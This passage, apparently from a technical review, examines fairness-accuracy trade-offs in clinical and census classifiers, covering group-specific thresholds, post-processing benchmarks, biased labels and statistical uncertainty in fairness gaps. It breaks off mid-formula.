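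Some of these thresholds are reversed, so that patients below them are treated and patients above them are not. Wilms and Heitz describe a treatment that can save the lives of sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. A patient gains 1 from the treatment if sick and loses 1 if healthy, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' average gains. The decision maker gains 1 for each sick patient treated and loses 0.5 for each healthy one, so without a fairness constraint it would treat everyone with a risk above 33%. In their simulated population, once the permitted difference fell below 0.18, the best rule, and so the one on the frontier, treated patients *above* a threshold in one group and *below* a threshold in the other. The second group had been gaining more, so the rule levelled it down. To lower that group's average with the least loss to the decision maker,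 it treated healthy people whom the treatment would harm, and then withheld treatment from the people most likely to need it.

The case for post-processing also depends on two conditions. First, the score must be close to the true risk. Cruz and Hardt used their 1,000 models to test whether real scores are close enough. Second, the hospital must be able to use the patient's group when it makes the prediction, which law or policy may forbid.

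If the classifier cannot use the patient's group, the best rule uses q, the probability that the patient belongs to group a given the rest of their data. For demographic parity with equal groups and λ = 0.1, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives each patient a threshold of 0.5 + 0.1 × (2q − 1). When the record leaves no doubt about the group, the threshold is 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for the other group, as before. A patient with q = 0.9 gets 0.58, and one whose record gives no hint of the group gets 0.5. Equal opportunity also requires the risk the patient would have as a member of each group. A single risk score contains none of this information, so choosing a cut-off for the score is no longer enough to reach the best trade-off.

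Training can produce such a rule without anyone intending it. Wilms and Heitz tested PF-SMG, a training method that searches for the whole frontier at once, on the task of predicting from US census data who earns more than $50,000. The classifier had no access to a person's sex, yet at a demographic parity gap of 0.05 its decisions approximated a lower threshold for one sex and a higher one for the other. A regulator who objects to separate thresholds may therefore also have to object to many fair-training methods, even those whose classifiers have no access to the protected attribute.

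### Where post-processing fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how badly post-processing can do. In their counterexample, half of all patients are sick. With numbers chosen for convenience, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a test result X matches it 80% of the time. Among patients with the same outcome, the test result does not depend on group.

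When the two clues conflict, group membership is more reliable, so the most accurate classifier flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its error rate is 10%. Post-processing its predictions to satisfy equalized odds raises the error rate to 50%, because the predictions contain only group membership, and the only way to equalise the groups' rates is to flag the same share of each group at random. Yet a classifier that follows only the test satisfies equalized odds exactly, with an error rate of 20%. Post-processing can't produce that classifier because the base classifier's predictions don't include the test result.

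This does not contradict Zeng and colleagues, who apply thresholds to the risk and not to yes-or-no predictions. The true risks in the example are as follows:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

A threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0 flags exactly the patients with a positive test. The risk score still contains the test result, so post-processing recovers the fair classifier. Post-processing would fail again if the model could use only one of group membership and the test result. The most accurate such model would use group membership and assign a risk of 90% to everyone in group 1 and 10% to everyone in group 0, so no threshold could separate patients within a group. Clinical scores are often deliberately limited to a handful of inputs, so this problem can also arise in practice. A developer who intends to adjust thresholds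 later should keep inputs that are informative within each group, even if they add little to overall accuracy.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, proved a similar but milder result. Some post-processing methods randomly flip a fraction of a classifier's yes-or-no predictions. If each group's curve of true positive rate against false positive rate is concave, moving the threshold gives the same true positive rates with fewer false positives than random flipping does. A frontier calculated by random flipping is therefore too low, and in their experiments several ordinary methods exceeded such a frontier that other researchers had proposed as a limit.

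### Group-balanced and group-skewed inputs

Overall accuracy doesn't show which group is made worse off when the gap between groups narrows. Liang and colleagues keep the groups separate in their definition of FA-dominance, and they plot one group's error rate against the other's. They found that the frontier's shape depends on a simple property of the inputs.

Group balance depends on how both groups fare under two algorithms, the one with the lowest possible error for group A and the one with the lowest possible error for group B. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed if the same group has lower error under both.

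One of their examples, put in clinical terms, is a yes-or-no test in a population where half of each group is sick. The test is right for 75% of group A and 67% of group B. Following the test is the best algorithm for both groups, and it gives group A the lower error, so the input is skewed. If the hospital doesn't know a patient's group, it can narrow the gap only by relying less on the test. Suppose it follows the test for half of its patients and tosses a coin for the rest. The error rates rise from 25% and 33% to 37.5% and 41.7%, and the gap falls from 8.3 points to 4.2. To close the gap, the hospital has to ignore the test and be wrong about half of the patients in each group. All these choices are on the frontier, because no other algorithm achieves the same gap with fewer errors.

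Now suppose that instead of the test, the hospital uses a marker that is high in sick members of group A but low in sick members of group B, and that is right 75% of the time when read correctly. If the hospital treats a high value as a sign of disease, the error rates are 25% in group A and 75% in group B. The opposite reading reverses them. Each group does better under its own best algorithm, so the input is balanced. Mixing the two readings lowers one group's error rate and raises the other's, until both reach 50%. No move along this frontier hurts both groups.

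Liang and colleagues proved that this difference holds in general. With group-balanced inputs, a proposal that narrows the gap by raising both groups' errors is never optimal, whatever weight someone gives to fairness. With group-skewed inputs, it can be optimal for someone who cares enough about equality. Hospitals can use this result to check such proposals, though it doesn't establish whether anyone *should* care that much. Skew can arise when the inputs have the same meaning in both groups but are more accurate for one, as when hospitals keep better records on high-income patients. The result also suggests that adding inputs that are informative about the worse-off group is a better remedy than ignoring information. The new inputs could make the inputs balanced overall, and then nobody would have a reason to raise both groups' errors.

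### What a ban on group identity costs

Now suppose the hospital may use group membership. With the balanced marker, it can interpret the value correctly for each group, which gives both an error rate of 25%. With the skewed test, it can keep following the test for group B and, if it wants to close the gap, decide by coin toss for a third of group A. Both error rates are then 33%. This is still levelling down, but much milder than being wrong about half of all patients. Liang and colleagues proved that when the inputs reveal the group, the worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, so the only remaining choice is how much of the better-off group's advantage to give up.

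| | Balanced marker | Skewed test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable error for the worse-off group, group known | 25% | 33% |
| The same, group unknown | 50% | 33% |
| Error in both groups with no gap, group known | 25% | 33% |
| The same, group unknown | 50% | 50% |

Banning the use of group identity makes everyone's preferred outcome worse when the input is the balanced marker. When the input is the skewed test, the ban doesn't affect the preferred outcome of a Rawlsian, who cares about the worse-off group, but it makes an egalitarian's much worse.

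Liang and colleagues proved this for a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else, such as a healthcare provider, chooses the most accurate algorithm. Under a mild condition, banning group identity is worse for every regulator with fairness-accuracy preferences if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced. The result is limited as an argument against bans because the regulator gains from group identity by controlling how it reaches the provider, for instance by adding noise to one group's data. Few regulators can do this, and giving group identity unaltered to a provider who cares only about accuracy can be worse than a ban.

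The decision about whether to use group identity also affects which other inputs are worth using. When group identity is available, every regulator is worse off excluding any other input that would change a decision for someone in the worse-off group. Without group identity, an egalitarian regulator may do best to exclude a useful input, as in the example of the skewed test, where banning the test would close the gap. Removing race from a clinical algorithm may therefore create a case for removing laboratory tests too.

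### Estimating the limit from data

Nobody observes true risks. Hospital records show whether a patient had the disease, and most combinations of patient data occur only once. Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem.

Wang, He and colleagues, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023), defined the limit as the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach for each permitted gap. They wanted to separate aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data, from epistemic discrimination, which developers add by their choice of model. It is impossible to search every possible classifier, but accuracy and the usual gaps depend only on eight rates, the true and false positive and negative rates in each of two groups, so the search reduces to a linear programme with eight variables. It is harder to work out which combinations of the rates the data allow, and without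 that restriction the answer would always be a perfect classifier. This step requires an estimate of how likely each combination of outcome and group is for a given patient. Wang and colleagues concluded that leading methods already came close to the limit on standard tabular datasets, but that data with missing values left more room for improvement.

Chai and colleagues object that such estimates are hard to get right and can vary a lot. Wang and colleagues' limit is model-agnostic, meaning it applies to every classifier with the same inputs. Chai and colleagues instead estimate a model-specific limit, the best that any fairness method could achieve with one type of model, such as the image-recognition network ResNet-50. They assume that a fairness method cannot raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary training, or a group's accuracy above that of the better of two models, one trained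 on everyone and one on that group alone. For each permitted gap, they then look for the true positive and true negative rates that give the highest accuracy within these caps.

On census, reoffending and celebrity-photo data, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach barely changed under equalized odds as the permitted gap shrank, but fell noticeably under demographic parity. The researchers take the equalized-odds result as evidence that this criterion need not conflict with accuracy.

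That conclusion is too strong, because the caps limit accuracy but do not ensure that any classifier could produce the rates. Classifier P in the invented hospital finds 80 of 100 cases in group A with 60 false alarms, and 30 of 50 cases in group B with 45 false alarms. Suppose it found only 60 cases in group A, with 40 false alarms. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the equalized odds gap would be zero. Accuracy would be unchanged in both groups. Chai and colleagues' conditions allow this solution regardless of the risk score. Even if a classifier could achieve it, the hospital would miss 20 more cases in group A. Unless a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, a flat frontier does not show that fairness can be achieved without harm.

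When a disease is more common in one group, a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is provably no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same prediction. If a developer reports small gaps on both criteria between groups with very different rates of disease, the model probably has little predictive power.

Wilms and Heitz use a simpler method. Because the best rule is a threshold in each group, they need only the distribution of true risks within each group to find the limit, not which patient has which risk. In their simulation, they tried 1,000 thresholds per group, in both directions, and kept the combinations that no other dominated, out of 4 million. For the census data, they trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people and tried 100 thresholds for each sex on another 40,222. The resulting frontier dominated that of PF-SMG. Knowing each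 person's sex cannot fully explain this, because their rule was also more accurate with no fairness constraint, where the best threshold is the same for both sexes. They selected and evaluated the best combinations on the same people, which makes the result look better than it is, though probably not by much with 40,000 people.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent estimator, which works in a similar way but has statistical guarantees. It starts from soft labels, which are probabilities in place of yes-or-no outcomes. If 8 of 10 radiologists see a tumour on a scan, the scan's soft label is 0.8. The method needs only each patient's soft label and group. It estimates the thresholds for a given λ on one part of the sample. On the other part, it adds up the errors and the gap that those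 thresholds would produce, counting a flag on a patient with a soft label of 0.8 as 0.2 of an error. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the curve. Sharma and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values as the sample grows, provided the soft labels are the true risks.

They tested the method on simulated data, on photographs that many people had labelled, and on the census data. Over five runs, its curve showed less error than those of nearly all the competing methods, as expected for an estimate of the lowest possible error. The exception was MIFPO, another way of estimating the limit for demographic parity, which often showed even less error. Sharma and colleagues argue that MIFPO calculates a bound that may be impossible for any classifier to reach. Several competing methods also made more errors than the estimated minimum even with no fairness constraint,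 so the constraint does not explain all of their distance from the limit.

A hospital should be careful with this comparison, because it rarely has soft labels. For the census data, Sharma and colleagues used the output of a logistic regression instead, which the guarantees do not cover. Suppose a model gives a risk of 90% to patients whose true risk is 80%. The estimate of the lowest possible error rate for these patients will be 10%, when it is really 20%. Overconfident scores make the limit look better than it is, so every real method appears to fall short of it. Calibration within each group is the first thing to check before using such a curve to judge a clinical model.

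### Biased labels

All of these estimates treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Some critics argue that much of the apparent trade-off comes from errors in the records. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 200 high-risk patients, of whom 70% have a disease. Doctors diagnose every case in group A but only 60% of those in group B. The records then show the disease in only 42% of group B's high-risk patients, so a model that accurately predicts the recorded outcome and uses a 50% threshold flags the high-risk patients in group A and nobody in group B.

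To satisfy demographic parity, the hospital also flags the 200 high-risk patients in group B. According to its records, 84 of these flags are correct and 116 are false alarms. Before, the records showed 84 missed cases in this group of patients, so measured accuracy over all 2,000 patients falls by 1.6 points. But 140 of the 200 are actually sick, so true errors fall from 140 to 60 and true accuracy rises by 4 points. The constraint appeared to reduce accuracy only because the hospital measured accuracy against the same faulty diagnoses that had caused the gap.

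Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea in controlled conditions by varying the amount and type of bias in the data. They found that the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once the evaluation accounted for the bias, and that the two sometimes improved together. Dutta and colleagues (2020) argued on theoretical grounds that accuracy need not conflict with criteria such as equal opportunity, but Chai and colleagues reply that this argument depends on strong assumptions about the data and the classifier.

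The objection holds for labels like these, and auditors found a badly chosen outcome label in at least one widely used hospital algorithm. But a trade-off remains if the disease really is rarer in group B, because demographic parity will then reduce true accuracy. A hospital cannot tell from its records alone whether this is so. It would have to check the diagnoses themselves, for instance by testing a random sample of patients in both groups.

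## Controlled benchmarks: comparing methods on equal terms

In theory, no fairness method can beat post-processing that sets a separate threshold for each group, provided the risk score is accurate and the hospital knows each patient's group. Yet hundreds of papers have reported methods that do. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors in the comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is, and they trained 11,000 models to check.

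### Two errors in earlier comparisons

One error was to build the competing methods on different base models. For example, a new training method might use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and reach 81% accuracy with a gap of 0.05, while post-processed logistic regression reaches 79% at the same gap. If gradient boosting is 82% accurate without any constraint and logistic regression is 79.5% accurate, the new method leads only because it started from a better model. Reducing the gap would have lowered its accuracy by a full point, compared with half a point for post-processing, so post-processing the gradient boosting model might have done better still.

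The other mistake was to compare methods at different levels of slack. Most training methods leave some gap, whereas researchers usually applied post-processing to remove the gap entirely. Closing the last part of a gap adds the most errors, so a method that closed only half the gap would look more accurate even if both methods lay on the same frontier. In the earlier example with two groups of equal size, it would appear to make 26 fewer errors per 10,000 patients. Researchers made this mistake partly because popular software could only post-process to exact equality.

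### Unprocessing

To put different base models on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained with a fairness constraint and undo the constraint, which they call unprocessing. They illustrate it with two models that predict income from census data. On the validation data, which they kept apart from the training data for making choices like this one, model A had the highest accuracy and model B had the highest average of accuracy and fairness. A is more accurate and B has the smaller gap, so neither dominates the other. The comparison then takes four steps:

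1. Keep B's risk score but discard its thresholds.
2. For each group, find the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the validation data, whatever happens to the gap. Call the result B*.
3. Do the same to A to get A*. Both models are now free of any fairness constraint, so their accuracies are comparable.
4. Post-process the more accurate of the two to a range of gaps, including B's original gap, and see whether it beats B.

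A* turned out to be more accurate than B*, and the post-processed versions of A dominated those of B.

Unprocessing works when a fairness constraint has mostly shifted the scores. For example, a training method could reproduce the decisions from the earlier thresholds of 60% for one group and 40% for the other by lowering every score in the first group by ten points, raising every score in the second by ten, and using a single 50% threshold. Setting thresholds on the shifted scores of 40% for the first group and 60% for the second would then restore the original unconstrained classifier. If training had instead left the scores unable to separate sick from healthy patients within a group, no choice of thresholds could recover the lost accuracy. B* would be less accurate than A*, and the difference would measure how much information B's score had lost.

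Unprocessing hardly changed A itself. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated in every group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that with such scores the same threshold minimises errors in all groups.

The fourth step is still needed because higher unconstrained accuracy does not guarantee a better frontier. In a counterexample by Woodworth and colleagues, the most accurate model became useless after post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested whether this happens with real data.

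### Post-processing with slack

A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. Random choices between thresholds add the straight lines between points of the curve, and together these points form a region, the curve's convex hull. To post-process with slack r, Cruz and Hardt pick one point in each group's region so as to minimise

cost of a false alarm × P(Y = 0) × FPR + cost of a missed case × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

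where FPR and TPR are the rates for all patients together. The groups' true positive rates may differ by at most r, and so may their false positive rates. Everything in this problem is linear, so standard software solves it in a few seconds.

With r = 0, all groups must share one point that lies in every group's region, so the group with the least informative scores limits the others. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 15%, the hospital can use the score to detect 80% of cases in group A but only 70% in group B. If group B's point stays fixed, exact equality forces the hospital to miss another 10% of the cases in group A by ignoring the score for some of its patients and deciding at random. A slack of 0.10 lets both groups keep their best thresholds. In an example with real curves from Cruz and Hardt, a slack of only 0.05 made randomising unnecessary. A hospital that worries about levelling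 down therefore has a reason to avoid exact equality, in addition to the loss of accuracy.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary types of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods, learned fair representations and a correlation remover, change the data before training. The correlation remover removes the linear relation between the inputs and the group. The other three, exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, act during training. Not every method works with every model, so there were 20 combinations, including the four models on their own. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 randomly chosen settings of its hyperparameters, the options a developer fixes before training, which made 1,000 models per experiment.

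The 11 experiments used six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and the sixth was medical. Each census dataset was used in two experiments, one with four racial groups and one with only the two largest.

They trained every model on 60% of the census records, unprocessed all 1,000 on a 20% validation set, and picked the one with the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then post-processed this model at increasing slack and compared the resulting line with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

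In every experiment, the line dominated or matched every other model, within statistical error. If anything, the set-up favoured the other models, because Cruz and Hardt chose the post-processed model before looking at the test data, while the other models' frontier on the plot consisted of whichever ones did best on those data.

Here are the models that won the selection in the experiments with four groups:

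| Dataset | Predicts | People | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting alone |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting alone |
| ACSTravelTime | Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |
| ACSMobility | Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search |
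| ACSEmployment | Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |

On three of the five datasets, the best risk score came from a fairness method, so a developer who trained only ordinary models would have started from a less accurate score. But thresholds alone closed the gap, so this result doesn't support the claim that fairness methods offer a better trade-off. Cruz and Hardt suggest that computing time may partly explain the better scores. Exponentiated gradient, for example, takes at least ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting, and a longer search can find a better model even when fairness isn't the goal.

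On the income data, the gap of the most accurate model fell from 0.38 with four groups to 0.16 with two. In the two-group experiments, the gap was below 0.1 on four of the five datasets and below 0.01 on two. Comparing methods on those two datasets can show very little, since there is almost no gap for any method to close.

### The medical expenditure data

The experiment closest to health care used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which asks families across the United States about their use of medical services. The task was to predict whether a person would use services at least ten times in a year, counting office visits, outpatient and emergency visits, hospital stays and home visits. Cruz and Hardt compared Hispanic, non-Hispanic white and non-white people. They trained on 23,380 people, used 10,020 for validation and tested on 15,675 from a later panel of the survey. Testing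 on a later panel is closer to how a hospital would use a model than testing on a random split.

Post-processing the most accurate model again matched or dominated everything else. But the margins of error were the widest in the study, so a match is weaker evidence here than on the census data, and a modest advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed. Cruz and Hardt also point out that a model trained on fewer people may produce scores further from the true risks, in which case post-processing could fail. Many clinical datasets are smaller than this one. In addition, the outcome measures how much care people use, which can differ from how ill they are.

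### How far the result reaches

All six datasets are tables with at most a few dozen columns, and on such data gradient boosting probably estimates the true risks closely. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or free text, so the result is little evidence about models that read scans or clinical notes. They measured fairness only by the equalized odds gap, and they take no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates. A hospital cannot apply the result if it does not record patients' group or is not allowed to use it.

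Using accuracy as the other axis also affects the comparison. The formula can weight false alarms and missed cases differently, but the experiments counted all errors equally. The model that makes the fewest errors at a 50% threshold may not be the one that best separates patients with an 8% risk from those with a 12% risk. A hospital that uses a 10% threshold should count a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, both when it selects the model and when it sets the group thresholds.

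### Fairea: beating a deliberately spoiled model

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, proposed a different test, which asks whether a fairness method does better than damaging the model at random. They take the original model, choose 10% of its predictions at random and replace them with the more common outcome. They repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where everyone gets the same prediction and the gap in flagging rates is zero. The line through these points is the baseline. A fairness method then falls into one of five regions:

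| Region | Accuracy compared with the original model | Gap compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Smaller |
| Good trade-off | Lower, but above the baseline | Smaller |
| Poor trade-off | Lower, and below the baseline | Smaller |
| Inverted trade-off | Higher | Larger |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger |

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 49% of the results were poor or worse: 15% fell below the baseline, and 34% had both lower accuracy and a larger fairness gap.

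The baseline can be very hard to beat when performance is measured by accuracy and the disease is uncommon. Classifier P in the invented hospital has an accuracy of 85.5% and a gap of 0.20. Most patients there are healthy, so Fairea would replace predictions with "no flag". Replacing 80% of them cuts the gap to 0.04 and lowers accuracy only to 85.1%. Classifier R has the same gap of 0.04 but an accuracy of 84.0%, so it falls in the poor region, even though it finds 118 of the 150 cases and P with 80% of its predictions replaced finds 22.

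*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by applying Fairea with five performance measures, including accuracy and macro-recall. Macro-recall is the average of the share of sick patients who are flagged and the share of healthy patients who aren't. R scores 81.8% on it and P scores 80.5%, so the move from P to R is a win-win by this measure.

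Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods, counting variants separately, with seven types of model on eight tasks, and repeated each combination 50 times with a new random split of the data. Averaged over three fairness gaps and five measures of performance, 25% of results were lose-lose. Reweighting, which gives each training record a weight that depends on its group and outcome, did best by region, with 77% of its results in the win-win or good regions, but 12% were still lose-lose. The results also depended on the choice of axes: over all methods, 42% were win-win or good when the axes were accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates, compared with 59% when they were macro-recall and demographic parity.

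Chen and colleagues also counted how often each method had the best trade-off, measured by how far it lay above the baseline. No method came first in more than 30% of the scenarios. Equalized-odds post-processing came first in only 4%, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt.

Most of the contradiction probably comes from the version of post-processing that they tested. It randomly changes a model's yes-or-no predictions without using the risk score, and it aims for exactly equal rates. Chai and colleagues proved that random changes of this kind do worse than moving a threshold. The count also included demographic parity, which the method doesn't target. Half of the tasks used two datasets that Cruz and Hardt rejected as benchmarks. They rejected the COMPAS data on reoffending because of measurement biases and inputs that leak the outcome, and a set of 1,000 German credit records from the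 1970s because it does not reliably record a person's sex.

The medical task gave the opposite result. Using data on 15,830 people from MEPS, Chen and colleagues found that a form of reject option classification came first most often, in 39% of scenarios. This is also a post-processing method. Among people whose scores are close to the threshold, it gives the favourable prediction to those in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the rest. In effect, it sets a different threshold for each group.

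Fairea can catch methods that do more harm than good, but it cannot establish that a method is the best available. Its baseline is built by discarding predictions, so a method can beat it easily and still be worse than post-processing. Fairea also fails for some fairness measures, including the gap in overall error rates that Liang and colleagues use in their main definition of FA-dominance. In the invented hospital, flagging nobody is wrong for 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The spoiled models therefore end with a gap of ten points, up from three for P, so the baseline shows no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

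### Whether the finding still stands

The 2023 finding still holds when the data are tabular, fairness is measured by gaps in error rates, and group membership is known. Most recent experiments either agree with it or test other conditions, but the opposite view persists. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, states that methods acting during training typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimize accuracy and fairness at the same time. The results from the 11,000 models are hard to reconcile with that claim, though it is a reasonable guess about how such methods should behave.

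*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) offers the closest thing to independent support. It compares methods on four datasets, using both original and synthetic records. A program generates the synthetic records with added noise so that they reveal very little about any one person, which might let hospitals share data. Two post-processing methods, reject option classification and equalized-odds post-processing, were often on or near the frontier. Methods that act during training kept more of the accuracy on synthetic data but closed less of the gap. Equalized-odds post-processing rarely came first for Chen and colleagues, but they credited only the best method in each scenario.

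Combining fairness constraints during training with post-processing does not seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes an experiment on two tabular datasets in which training reduced the equalized odds gap to a set level and post-processing then reduced it further. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

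Post-processing can still go wrong in ordinary use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the group thresholds of a popular software package to eight prediction tasks, including one on MEPS. When the original demographic parity gap was above 0.2, the thresholds reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When it was below 0.05, they increased it in three of four, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. The five failures with large gaps all reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data not used to train the model. A model's scores look more accurate on training data than on new patients, so thresholds chosen on training data may not carry over. Cruz and Hardt had avoided this by using validation data. Narla also found that identical runs gave different results until he fixed a random seed, because the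 package randomises between thresholds.

The most direct challenge is *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, which introduces a method that retrains the model with post-processing in mind. Post-processing changes the decision for patients whose risk lies between the ordinary threshold and the fair one. The method transforms the inputs so that these patients' scores gather close to the fair threshold. With demographic parity as the fairness measure, it had a larger hypervolume than plain post-processing on all four datasets, averaged over five runs:

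| Dataset | Plain post-processing | New method |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult (census) | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.760 | 0.816 |

The evidence is weak on the two tabular datasets, where the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of plain post-processing, and stronger on the photographs. If the original network's scores had been the true risks, no transformation of the inputs could have improved on post-processing those scores, so a real gain implies that they were fairly inaccurate. Such errors are more likely for photographs than for tables, and may be likely for medical scans. Unprocessing both models would show how much of the gain came from a better risk score.

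Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend post-processing to several fairness criteria at once. Like Cruz and Hardt, they choose a true and a false positive rate for each group from the region that its ROC curve allows, then adjust the classifier, partly at random, to produce those rates. Positive predictive value is a ratio, so requiring it to be similar across groups makes the problem non-linear. To avoid this, they fix the value around which all groups must cluster, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for a range of values.

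Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on the income data with five groups and a neural network that was 79% accurate without constraints. An existing post-processing method aimed at equalized odds kept accuracy at 78% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.24 to 0.06. That is an excellent result on a plot of accuracy against equalized odds, but the gap in positive predictive value grew from 0.23 to 0.33, so the reliability of a flag differed even more between groups. Jiang and Dobriban then aimed for gaps of at most 0.05 in flagging rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive value together. They came close on all four, but accuracy fell to 69%. Better thresholds would not have helped, because even the best ones for that network, chosen using the test data, gave 69%.

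In another experiment, they asked for gaps of about 0.10 in three rates: the true positive rate, the positive predictive value and the share of unflagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates, which they had left unconstrained, rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

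## Statistical tests: whether an apparent win is more than chance

Classifier P in the invented hospital finds 80 of the 100 cases in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B, a gap of 0.20. Another 1,000 patients from the same population would have given different counts. A true positive rate r measured on n cases has a variance of about r(1 − r)/n, and the variances of the two groups add up, so the standard error of P's gap is

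√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.08

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.04 to 0.36. The true gap could be almost negligible or nearly twice as large as the one the hospital measured. P's accuracy of 85.5% is much more certain, with an interval from 83.3% to 87.7%.

### Why the fairness axis is noisier

All 1,000 patients count toward accuracy, but only the 150 with the disease count toward the gap in true positive rates. Group B's 50 cases account for three quarters of the gap's variance. Doubling group A's cases would reduce the standard error only from 0.08 to 0.075, while doubling group B's would reduce it to 0.063. If the disease were ten times as rare, with 10 cases in one group and 5 in the other, the standard error would be 0.25, larger than the gap. To estimate P's gap to within four percentage points, the hospital would need about 1,000 cases in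 each group, which at group B's prevalence of 10% means 10,000 patients from group B alone.

Plots usually show the absolute size of the gap, which also biases it upward. If a classifier's true positive rate were exactly 80% in both groups, samples of this size would still show an average gap of about 0.055, because a chance difference in either direction counts as unfairness. A perfectly fair classifier would therefore often show a gap at least as large as R's 0.04.

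### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

Q's gap of 0.06 has an interval from −0.08 to 0.20, which overlaps heavily with P's, but this overlap doesn't show that the two gaps might be equal. If P and Q treat group A identically, and Q flags everyone in group B whom P flags, then chance variation in group A affects both gaps equally and cancels out of the difference between them. That difference, 0.14, comes entirely from the seven extra cases that Q finds among group B's 50. Its standard error is 0.049, so its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.24. If the hospital had tested P and Q on separate samples of the same size, the standard error would have been 0.11, and the same difference could easily have been chance.

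The same check gives less support to R's dominance over Q, where the gaps are 0.04 and 0.06. R finds 38 of the 50 cases in group B and Q finds 37, so R's fairness advantage comes from one patient. R also makes 23 fewer errors than Q, which is more than chance would explain unless one classifier is right and the other wrong for more than about 140 patients. The evidence supports R being more accurate than Q, but not fairer.

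The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Two models tested on the same patients usually have a large positive covariance because they tend to fail on the same people. Auerbach and colleagues report the figures for an existing hospital algorithm and a possible replacement. On their scale, the two models' gaps had variances of 10 and 10.83 and a covariance of 6.85, so the variance of the difference was 7.13. With separate samples it would have been 20.83, and matching the precision of the shared sample would have taken almost three times as many patients.

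Many papers instead report the standard deviation over several training runs. If every run uses the same test patients, this figure measures how much the result varies with the randomness of training, but not how much it varies with the choice of test patients. For a small group, the choice of patients may matter far more.

### Choosing the best points on the test data

A frontier consists of the classifiers that did best, some of them by luck. Suppose a method has 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 84%, and their errors on 1,000 test patients are independent. The best of the 20 will show an accuracy of about 86% on average. The problem is worse for fairness. If every setting has a true gap of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, there is an 85% chance that at least one will show a gap smaller than 0.02. Real settings of one method make similar errors, so the bias is smaller than this,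 but it still grows with the number of settings. A developer who tries 100 settings of a new method and ten of an old one therefore gives the new method an advantage even if the two are equally good.

The remedy is to choose the classifiers on validation data and then measure them on test data, as Cruz and Hardt did for their post-processed model. Some will turn out to be dominated on the test data. A developer should leave these on the plot, since removing them would mean selecting classifiers on the test data.

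### An interval around the best achievable curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show that a curve without an interval can mislead. They measured one model's curve on two random halves of 2,000 records from the COMPAS data on reoffending. One curve lay clearly beyond the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%, so a reader who thought the curves came from different methods would have judged one method better.

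Taufiq and colleagues construct an interval around the best curve that a given type of model could achieve. They first train one model to cover all values of the penalty weight λ. Ordinary training fixes λ in advance, so a curve with 40 points requires 40 models. They instead give the model λ as an extra input and draw a new value for each batch of training records. After training, they can enter any λ and get approximately the classifier that separate training would have produced. Training the single model took about 105 minutes in their experiments, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 separate models.

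They then use records held back from training to measure how uncertain each point is. One tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that with probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy lies within

δ = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

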